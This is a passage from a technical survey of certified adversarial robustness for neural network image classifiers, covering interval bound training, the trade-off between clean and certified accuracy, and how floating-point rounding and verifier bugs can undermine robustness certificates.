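We can see how training tightens intervals by letting it change one weight in the two-neuron network. Let z1 = x1 + a·x2 and z2 = x1 − a·x2, where a = 1 gives the original network. For a between 0 and 1, the bounds are:

| a | True worst margin | Linear bound | Interval bound | Margin at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c − 2 | c − 3 | c − 4 | c − 1 |
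| 0.5 | c − 2 | c − 2.5 | c − 3 | c − 0.5 |
| 0 | c − 2 | c − 2 | c − 2 | c |

The interval bound is c − 2 − 2a, so training on it pushes *a* towards zero until the bound is exact. Adversarial training doesn't do this if PGD finds (1, 0), because the margin there doesn't depend on *a*. But at *a* = 0 the output no longer depends on x2, so the network can't learn a task that requires x2.

The intervals were loose because x2 affects the margin with opposite signs through the two neurons, an example of the dependency problem. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proved a general version of this for networks with two layers of weights and no ReLUs. Intervals are exact for every input box only if, for each input and output, the effects through all the hidden neurons have the same sign. In a network that meets this condition and has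 d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, the signs of at most 2d − 1 of the d² overall input-to-output effects can be chosen freely. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 out of 100.

Tightness is the width of the true output range divided by the width of the interval, so a value of 1 means the intervals are exact. For a randomly initialised linear network with 500 hidden neurons, the theory gives about 0.056, which means the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls with the square root of the network's width and exponentially with its depth. For ReLU networks, it was measured over very small boxes, where no neuron switches on or off.

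IBP training on CIFAR-10 raised tightness to as much as 0.98, while PGD training hardly changed it. The table compares several methods on the same four-layer architecture. COLT trains with a linear relaxation and no intervals, and IBP-R uses interval bounds only as a small penalty. Their accuracies come from earlier papers.

| Training | Tightness at 2/255 | Certified accuracy | Tightness at 8/255 | Certified accuracy |
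|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | not measured | 0.007 | not measured |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At ε = 2/255, the networks with the highest certified accuracy have very loose intervals, so tight intervals are not necessary if the verifier is good enough. At 8/255, the two methods with tight intervals do better. Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both values of ε. In a separate test at 2/255, Mao and colleagues reduced λ, which sets the size of SABR's box, and found that both clean and certified accuracy improved until λ reached 0.4, by which point tightness had fallen below 0.5.

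Certified training also leaves few unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues put the share at about 1% for the networks and perturbations usually studied. This helps linear bounds and branch-and-bound, but it also limits how the network's behaviour can change within an image's perturbation set.

Stable neurons alone don't make interval bounds exact. Adding 2 to both pre-activations in the original two-neuron network keeps both neurons on over the whole square, so the linear bound becomes exact. The interval bound is still too low by 2 because x2 has opposite effects through the two neurons.

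Making the network larger only partly compensates for these restrictions. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, the share of training images they could certify with intervals peaked at seven layers. Widening the networks kept helping, but by less each time.

### The paradox of certified training

Training on intervals often works best, even though tighter relaxations give a better estimate of the worst case. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional MNIST network with five relaxations and certified each version at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. They scored tightness separately, by measuring how many images each relaxation certifies on a standard network across a range of radii.

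| Relaxation | Tightness score | Loss continuous? | Sensitive to the weights? | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | Yes | No | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | No | No | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without switching | 2.15 | No | Yes | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | Yes | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | Yes | 70.2% |

Wang and colleagues' symbolic intervals are provably at least as tight as ordinary intervals, so if ordinary intervals certify a network at some radius, symbolic intervals do too. With perfect optimisation, training on symbolic intervals could therefore never give a worse result. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the worse results seen in practice must come from gradient descent, which finds worse weights when the relaxation is tighter.

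The paradox is strongest when ε is large. Lee and colleagues compared Wong and Kolter's bound with IBP on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, Wong and Kolter's bound gave the higher certified accuracy, 51.5% against 44.6%. IBP was ahead at 8/255, by 29.1% to 27.0%, and at 16/255, by 21.7% to 17.9%. They certified each network with the bound used to train it, so differences between the verifiers affect these figures.

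### Jumps and bends in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make some losses hard to minimise, one of which is discontinuity. CROWN sets the slope of its lower bound to 0 or 1 by comparing u with |l|, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the slope and make the bound jump.

CROWN's bound jumps in this way in the two-neuron network with margin c + h1 − h2. If we add 0.01 to z1, CROWN uses a slope of 1 for the first neuron and the bound is c − 2.99. If we subtract 0.01 instead, the slope is 0 and the bound is c − 2, although the true worst margin hardly changes. The gradient doesn't reveal the jump because it describes the bound only very close to the current weights. Symbolic intervals have a different kind of jump, when a neuron becomes stable and the method switches from numbers to an exact formula.

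The other property is sensitivity, the complexity of the bound as a function of the weights. If we move the first layer's weights along a straight line, an interval bound changes in straight segments. The upper lines of CROWN and DeepZ have slope u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on the weights, and each further layer combines many such fractions. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the final bound can, in the worst case, be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. A loss built on such a bound could have many local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

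To test the effect of jumps separately, Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's intervals during training. One version always widened them by the same amount. The others widened them by at most that amount, but the widening varied and jumped at regular points, so their intervals were tighter. The constant version reached 80.0% certified accuracy. A version with few jumps reached 81.8%, and one with jumps a thousand times as frequent reached 57.0%, though its four runs differed widely. A little extra tightness therefore helped when there were few jumps, but frequent jumps more than cancelled the benefit.

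They also redesigned the existing relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity. None of the new versions did better than IBP, because improving one property usually made another worse.

Lee and colleagues had independently measured how much the loss varied along each gradient step. At the start of training, when ε was small, the loss from Wong and Kolter's linear bounds was 0.85 and the IBP loss was 1.64. But as ε increased, the loss from the linear bounds varied much more, while the IBP loss remained smooth. Lee and colleagues suggest that tight bounds lead training to weights that suit a small ε, and that the variation in the loss then prevents training from finding weights that suit a larger ε.

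One version of CROWN-IBP chooses its lower slopes with one gradient step, which sets most of them to zero. This made the bound tighter and the loss smoother. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, its certified accuracy was 30.3%, compared with 29.1% for IBP. At 2/255, it was 50.6%, compared with 44.6%. Setting every lower slope to zero also gave a smooth loss, but the bounds were looser and the networks performed worse.

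### Smoothing the loss

If rough losses cause the paradox, smoothing them should let tight relaxations do better. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. This average has no jumps, and its local minima are less sharp.

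The average can't be computed exactly, but two methods, PGPE and RGS, can estimate it. PGPE evaluates the loss after adding a random change to the weights and after subtracting it, much as the SPSA attack does with pixels. It needs no gradients, but it takes a lot of computation. RGS averages ordinary gradients at randomly changed weights. Two samples are enough, so training takes about twice as long.

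The table shows certified accuracy for a small convolutional network, using the same complete verifier throughout.

| Data and ε | IBP, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

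With ordinary gradients, IBP gives a better network than DeepPoly in every row, so the paradox is not just a result of certifying each network with its own relaxation. With PGPE, DeepPoly is better in every row, but IBP with ordinary gradients is the best of the four combinations at the two larger values of ε. Only the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks, so smoothing is not the only difference between them and the ordinary runs.

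RGS allows a cleaner comparison because Balauca and colleagues used the same training settings with and without it. On a somewhat larger CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.2% to 54.9%, while MTL-IBP reached 53.8%. Even without smoothing, DeepPoly did much better than IBP, which reached 45.4%. DeepPoly bounds required too much computation for the seven-layer network on which MTL-IBP reached 63.2%, so smoothing has not made tight relaxations the best choice overall.

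### How far the explanations agree

Lee et al., Jovanović et al. and Balauca et al. all attribute the paradox to optimisation, but they differ on what makes a loss hard to minimise. Jovanović et al. object that Lee et al.'s theory assumes a continuous loss, although the losses produced by CROWN, CROWN-IBP and symbolic intervals are all discontinuous. Discontinuity can't be the whole explanation, since DeepZ has a continuous loss and still trains poorly. The smoothing experiments support the optimisation explanation but don't show which property matters most, because smoothing reduces both discontinuity and sensitivity.

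Mao and colleagues explain why IBP's loose bounds can work at all. IBP training changes the network until the intervals are nearly exact, at least when ε is large, so a tighter relaxation has little left to improve. On Gowal and colleagues' MNIST network at ε = 0.3, an exact solver certified only another 0.16% of the images.

It is less clear why IBP still performs best at large ε after smoothing. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large perturbations require stronger regularisation, which intervals provide as a side effect. If so, looseness is partly an advantage in training, and not only a drawback accepted in exchange for a smooth loss. They add that the paradox may have other, undiscovered causes.

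## What certified robustness costs in accuracy

Networks trained for certification usually classify fewer unperturbed images correctly than other networks. The drop in accuracy can be very small or very large, depending on the dataset, perturbation radius, architecture and training settings.

### One architecture trained three ways

*AD-CERT* is the training method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It uses an adversarially trained network (the teacher) to train a second network with the same seven-layer architecture (the student). The student's loss is a weighted sum of the usual IBP loss and a term that measures how far the student's class probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean image.

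The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target for the differences between its logits. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 to two classes, the best difference is ln 8, or about 2.1. Ordinary adversarial training has no such limit, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

For *CTBENCH*, a benchmark for certified training, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) also trained this architecture for clean accuracy alone. The second column of the table gives their figures. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. All figures are percentages.

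| Data and ε | Standard network, clean | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
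| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

The teachers have no certified accuracy column because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The study records this as roughly zero, but ten images are a small sample. Even if 26% of the images were certifiable, all ten would fail about 5% of the time.

The standard network in the table is also much less accurate than the best available. Large networks pretrained on other images have exceeded 99% on CIFAR-10 since about 2020. The student at 8/255 is about 45 points behind them, and about eight of those points come from the smaller architecture and training set.

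### Where the accuracy goes

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points at ε = 2/255 and by 17.7 points at 8/255, compared with standard training. These drops come from training on worst-case images, without any certification, and their size depends on the training recipe. Another teacher model in the study, trained for longer at 8/255, had 78.71% clean accuracy but only 35.93% under AutoAttack.

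At 8/255, the certifiable student loses another 19.9 points of clean accuracy and 5.3 points of attack accuracy relative to its adversarially trained teacher. The two share an architecture and a training set, so the extra loss comes from the way the student was trained. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A linear classifier, for example, is trivial to certify but may have tiny margins. On MNIST at 0.3, making the network certifiable raised its attack accuracy by 0.8 points.

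**From attack accuracy to certified accuracy.** The student at 8/255 leaves only 0.85% of the test images undecided, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points to its certified accuracy. Loose relaxations may still cause much of the loss in accuracy, but only by changing the weights during training.

### Why attacks and proofs nearly agree

The last difference is small because certified training leaves few unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons in the CTBENCH networks by adding noise to each image 50 times and counting the neurons that switched between active and inactive. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as a recent form of adversarial training.

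This helps attacks as well as verifiers. The loss has fewer bends, so the gradient at one point is a better guide to the loss elsewhere in the set, and attacks find more of the errors. The upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy therefore both move closer to the true value.

A small difference between attack and certified accuracy does not show that a network is good. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has clean, attack and certified accuracies of 10%. In CTBENCH at 2/255, the difference is 0.1 percentage points for IBP and 3.3 for MTL-IBP, which adds an attack loss to the interval loss. Yet certified accuracy is 64.4% with MTL-IBP and 56.0% with IBP.

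### Why one configuration can mislead

Every certified training method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original paper on MTL-IBP reported 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, while CTBENCH reported 78.82% and 64.41% for the same method. Neither result is better on both measures, but if they had come from different methods, a reader comparing only certified accuracy would have thought one method was better.

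Mao and colleagues also made the comparison in CTBENCH fairer by using the same architecture, code library and complete verifier for every method and tuning the settings systematically. They corrected faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, and added regularisation where networks had overfitted.

Almost every method improved in CTBENCH, and the advantage of newer methods over IBP shrank when ε was large. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best newer method's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 points in the literature to 0.15 in CTBENCH. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the lead was 0.13 points, though MTL-IBP also had almost six points more clean accuracy than IBP.

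Kaulen and colleagues argue that even this comparison is incomplete, because it gives one configuration per method and often favours certified accuracy. They compare Pareto fronts instead. A configuration is on a method's front if no other configuration does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

### How the trade-off curves were traced

Training and verifying every combination of settings would take too long, so Kaulen and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the configuration most likely to extend the front. For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 training runs each, varying the learning rate, the training schedule, the ε used in training, the attack settings and each method's own trade-off parameters.

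During the search, they measured certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, which are fast but incomplete. They then ran α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, on the configurations on the front, leaving out near-duplicates. The fast verifiers and α,β-CROWN ranked these configurations similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. Agreement was almost perfect at 8/255 but sometimes weaker elsewhere, so the search may have missed some networks that only a complete verifier can certify.

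The table compares CTBENCH's results with configurations that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their fronts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255: CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255: CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
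| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the two smaller radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front. SABR is ahead where clean accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contribute, with IBP and CROWN-IBP at higher clean accuracies and SABR and MTL-IBP at higher certified accuracies, but the differences are small.

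Poor tuning had held back the older methods. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine percentage points of clean accuracy and four of certified accuracy at 2/255. Later work had dropped the gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss, and Kaulen and colleagues found that restoring it was crucial for both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely improved since 2021 for methods that train ReLU networks with intervals. An improved version of IBP reached 34.97% that year, and AD-CERT reached 35.84% in 2026, though its clean accuracy was also almost five points higher. Over three training runs, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% and MTL-IBP 35.05%, a difference smaller than MTL-IBP's standard deviation of 0.90 points.

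The new fronts also change how AD-CERT compares with other methods. Its study reports the best certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, 28.19%, but the tuned MTL-IBP network certifies 30.67% with almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the selected MTL-IBP configurations have slightly higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT but slightly lower certified accuracy. AD-CERT had much less tuning, so its front might improve too.

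### Tuning on the test set

All these figures are probably too high. Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches, using a fifth of the training images as a validation set. Every front at 2/255 and almost every front at 8/255 was worse than the one tuned on the test set. Holding out training images can itself lower accuracy, so tuning on the test set may not explain the whole difference.

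Chance also affects which configurations reach the front, because each was trained only once during the search. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected configurations with three random seeds, some were worse than others on both measures.

### Is the cost inherent in the data?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave a well-known argument that robustness can conflict with accuracy in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. There are also 900 weak features, each with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1.

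A classifier that averages the weak features predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy. But an attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift every weak feature so that its mean becomes −0.1y, which lowers accuracy to 0.1%. A perturbation this small can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

Every classifier has this problem, because after the shift, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with a clean error of δ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. For example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

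The argument works because the perturbation makes the two classes overlap. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that the classes do not overlap in several real image datasets, including CIFAR-10. Images with different labels in these datasets are more than 2ε apart at the usual values of ε. A function that gives each point the label of its nearest image would therefore be accurate and robust on all of those images.

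This reply shows that a suitable function exists for the images in the dataset. It does not show that a network can compute the function, or that the function would classify new photographs correctly. The nearest-image rule classifies new photographs poorly. The dispute is therefore about which functions networks can represent and which they can learn from limited data.

### The part played by architecture

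Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved that an architecture can force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even when the data do not. They considered inputs made of d zeros and ones. Any two different inputs are 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so some classifier is robust at every input up to a radius of 1/2.

They then looked at standard Lipschitz networks, which guarantee robustness by keeping the absolute weights into each neuron to a sum of at most 1. Suppose a single weighted sum has to separate the all-zero input from every input with exactly one 1. At least one of the d weights is no larger than 1/d, so switching on that input raises the sum by at most 1/d. The decision threshold lies between the two values, so one of them is within 1/(2d) of it, and the certified radius there is no larger than that. For an image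 with 784 pixels, this is at most about 0.0006.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to standard Lipschitz networks of any depth. Taking the maximum of the inputs solves the problem, because the maximum goes from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 1/2 gives the full radius.

In the SortNet architecture, each neuron sorts its adjusted inputs by size and takes a weighted sum in which the weights shrink geometrically. If every input moves by at most ε, so does every value in the sorted list. The output also moves by at most ε, because the weights sum to at most 1. Each logit therefore moves by at most ε, and a prediction is certified whenever its margin exceeds 2ε.

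On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet has 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 4.6 points higher than AD-CERT's and its clean accuracy is slightly higher, so at least some of the accuracy lost at this radius is due to the usual combination of ReLU networks and interval training. But SortNet certifies at most 56.94% at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet, both well below AD-CERT.

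Network size may also affect certified accuracy. Earlier Lipschitz networks usually had no more than 32 million parameters, and the billion-parameter networks in *LipNeXt* raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to eight points at an ℓ2 radius of 1. This is evidence against a fixed limit on certified accuracy for ℓ2 balls, but it may not apply to ℓ∞ balls, where Zhang and colleagues found standard Lipschitz networks to be much more limited.

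### The part played by data

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) cite work arguing that robust training needs far more data than standard training. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, they trained generative models on the original images alone and added the generated images to the training data. This substantially narrowed the gap between networks adversarially trained with and without additional real photographs.

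Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, tried the same with certifiable networks. In each pass through the data, 70% of the images came from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 rose to 41.78%, and its clean accuracy was 54.75%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28%.

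The networks with the largest gap between training and test accuracy gained most, as we would expect if a shortage of data had held them back. But ten million generated images helped only slightly more than one million did, so the amount of data was not the only limit.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) offers another explanation. Generated images are easier to classify on average, so adding them lowers the share of hard images and lets training focus on a robust boundary. Training on generated images alone made the results worse. If this explanation is right, the gain comes partly from a change in the mix of images and is weaker evidence of how much data robustness requires.

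Some images seem to be hard for every current method. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on the 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. For 452 of the images, certification failed on all six networks. If the failures were independent, there would almost certainly be no such images. These digits may be ambiguous within the perturbation set, which would make some loss of accuracy unavoidable. The methods may also share a weakness, since all six rely on interval bounds.

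Any network that is robust to perturbations large enough to make two classes overlap must lose some accuracy. But for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nobody has shown that the present loss is unavoidable, and changing the architecture and training on some generated images have already raised certified accuracy by six points.

### Choosing a point on the curve

A simple calculation can guide the choice. Suppose a share q of inputs will be attacked within the perturbation set, and assume pessimistically that the network is right on attacked inputs only if they are certified. Its expected accuracy is

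**(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · certified accuracy.**

In two of the tuned configurations at 8/255, SABR has 56.06% clean and 34.26% certified accuracy, and IBP has 50.98% and 35.35%. IBP is 1.09 points more accurate on attacked inputs but 5.08 points less accurate on the others, so it is the better choice only if more than 82% of inputs are attacked.

We can use the same formula to find when certified training is worthwhile. If every attack on the standard network succeeds, AD-CERT has the higher expected accuracy at 2/255 once about 16% of inputs are attacked, and at 8/255 once about 51% are.

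An adversarially trained network is a stronger alternative. At 8/255, the adversarially trained teacher has higher clean and attack accuracy than the student, so the student's only advantage is its proof. If half the inputs are attacked, the student has the higher expected accuracy only if the teacher's true robust accuracy is below 16%, compared with the 42% measured by AutoAttack. A certifiable network is therefore easiest to justify when the perturbations are small, when almost every input may be attacked, or when a proof is required by a rule. The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, attacked inputs should count ten times as much.

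The perturbation set should fit the application, because reducing ε improves the accuracy figures without making the system safer. Certified training also doesn't reliably improve accuracy on poor-quality images. On a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption, Mao and colleagues found that it greatly improved accuracy for some kinds and greatly reduced it for others.

Once ε is fixed, the main control is the weight on the interval loss. For AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, lowering this weight from 0.05 at first raised both clean and certified accuracy. Lowering it further kept raising clean accuracy, but certified accuracy collapsed. The useful weights are therefore no higher than the one that gives the highest certified accuracy, since larger weights reduce both accuracies. Within that range, raising clean accuracy lowers certified accuracy.

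This search should use held-out images and several training runs for each promising setting, with the test set kept for the final network. It can use a shorter time limit for verification. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found the same fronts with a limit of 100 seconds per image as with 1,000, and the shorter limit cut the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

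## Checking that a certificate holds for the system in use

A verifier can report a positive margin for a network that still fails in use. The deployed network may use different rounding from the proof, the verifier may have a bug, or an attacker may make a change outside the perturbation set. Even a correct certificate proves less about a new input than people often assume.

### Rounding in the deployed network

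Verifiers prove statements about real numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the standard 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neuron may add thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software library and the processor.

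These errors matter when a margin is close to zero. Suppose the two-neuron network has c = 2.00000001. Its true worst margin is 0.00000001, so it is robust, and a verifier using 64-bit arithmetic can certify it. Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the next number after 2 is about 2.00000024. Converting the network to 32-bit rounds c to 2, so the margin at (1, 0) becomes zero and the deployed network is no longer robust.

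Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to certify images for small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then ran the same weights with five standard convolution implementations and searched the certified sets for inputs that the running network misclassified. They found one in 82 of 320 combinations of image and implementation. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these failures, and the other four methods accounted for 8 to 18 each.

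The 82 cases don't give a failure rate for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard adjusted each image until its certified margin was barely above zero. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the adjusted ones. Its bounds are too loose to certify an image with almost no margin, which gives some accidental protection against rounding errors.

That protection disappears if the attacker also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN wrongly certified. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) caused a much worse failure in MIPVerify by adding a hidden behaviour to an MNIST classifier, so that a small change to one pixel altered its answer on every image. At ε = 0.1, MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were not robust, the same as for the original network, when the true figure was 100%. Because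 rounding had hidden part of the network from the verifier, the error was not limited to images with tiny margins.

Zombori and colleagues also found a partial check, which is to change every weight at random by at most one part in a billion. This did not affect the honest network's accuracy or verification results. When the change left the hidden behaviour in place, MIPVerify now exposed it on 98.3% of the test images. About half of such changes switch the hidden behaviour off instead, so the altered network is the one to certify and deploy. The check works against this attack, but they expect that other attacks are possible.

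### Sound rounding and its cost

A verifier can allow for its own rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1/3 three times. It stores 1/3 as the range from 0.333 to 0.334 and gets a sum between 0.999 and 1.01, which includes the true value of 1. Jia and Rinard note that DeepPoly already keeps bounds of this kind, and they consider the approach more practical for complete verifiers than exact arithmetic with fractions.

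A range that contains the exact value may not contain the value that the deployed network computes, because that network may add the terms in a different order and so round differently. A sound verifier has to cover every order the system could use. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error in any order is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. With 3,072 products of average absolute value 0.01, that is about 0.006. Actual errors are usually far smaller because most of them cancel, but the verifier has to add the full allowance at each neuron and carry it through the later layers. This takes more computation and widens the bounds, so images with small margins lose their certificates.

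The allowance also depends on the implementation. Winograd convolution computes different products, so it needs its own analysis. A single operation in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common on AI hardware, can be off by about 0.4%, which is 65,536 times the maximum error in the 32-bit format. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

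Quantised networks avoid the problem by restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error is below 0.004, then a computed value of 0.4963 must come from a correct result of 0.50. Rounding to the grid removes the error, so all implementations agree. However, researchers know less about how to train and verify such networks.

A simpler precaution is to require a certified margin well above zero. The largest margin Jia and Rinard's search overcame was 0.00032, so a threshold of 0.01 would have prevented all 82 failures. They warn that no fixed threshold gives a guarantee, because anyone who controls the network can multiply its logits by a large constant. For a network you trained yourself, you can run the verified and deployed versions on many inputs, record the largest difference between their logits, and accept only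 margins many times larger than that difference. This test is not a proof, but it also catches ordinary mistakes, such as certifying one version of the weights and deploying another.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their answers are wrong. At VNN-COMP, one wrong answer cancels the points for fifteen right ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives two counts of incorrect results, which also include missing counterexamples. For the second count, the organisers accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the property by up to 0.000001.

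| Tool (2025, regular problems) | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox is a special case because it searches for violations at sampled points and, if it finds none, reports that the property holds. Its developer calls that answer "high-confidence but unsound". The tolerance turned 382 of its 1,122 accepted "proofs" into errors.

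The organisers used two counts because some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another. A tool would find an input that violated the property, but when the organisers ran the network on that input using different hardware, rounding moved the output back across the boundary. They had not seen this in earlier competitions.

A tolerance solves this problem but can penalize correct proofs. The two-neuron network with c = 2.0000005 is robust, since its worst margin is 0.0000005. With a tolerance of 0.000001, the point (1, 0) still counts as a counterexample, so a tool that proves the network robust gets a penalty. Some of the additional errors in the last column may therefore be correct proofs.

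Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. The input of a counterexample must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise another tool's proof. The verdict in borderline cases still depends on that version of the software.

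Both counts can also miss errors. Nobody knows the right answer to most competition problems in advance, so a false proof is usually noticed only when another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proving every problem in a set about vision transformers. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an external solver.

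### Planted counterexamples

One way to catch such faults is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to contain a total of 206 hidden counterexamples. For each chosen input, they picked a random point in the perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. Adversarial training made the network resist attacks elsewhere in the set, and they discarded any counterexample that a stronger attack could find.

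The counterexamples have to be hidden because most verifiers start with an attack, and if it succeeds, the code that computes bounds doesn't run and goes untested. The benchmark also contains inputs without planted errors, so a developer can't assume that every claim of robustness is false. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The absence of errors for α,β-CROWN in the table is therefore good evidence that the 2025 version is reliable on those problems, but it doesn't guarantee the same for other versions or network types.

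The competition has since adopted a set of this kind, along with another made by translating logic formulas into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Half of the 100 formulas have a solution, and the organisers know which ones, so this set also catches tools that report a violation where none exists. Passing either test shows only that a verifier made no errors on those problems.

### Proofs that another program can check

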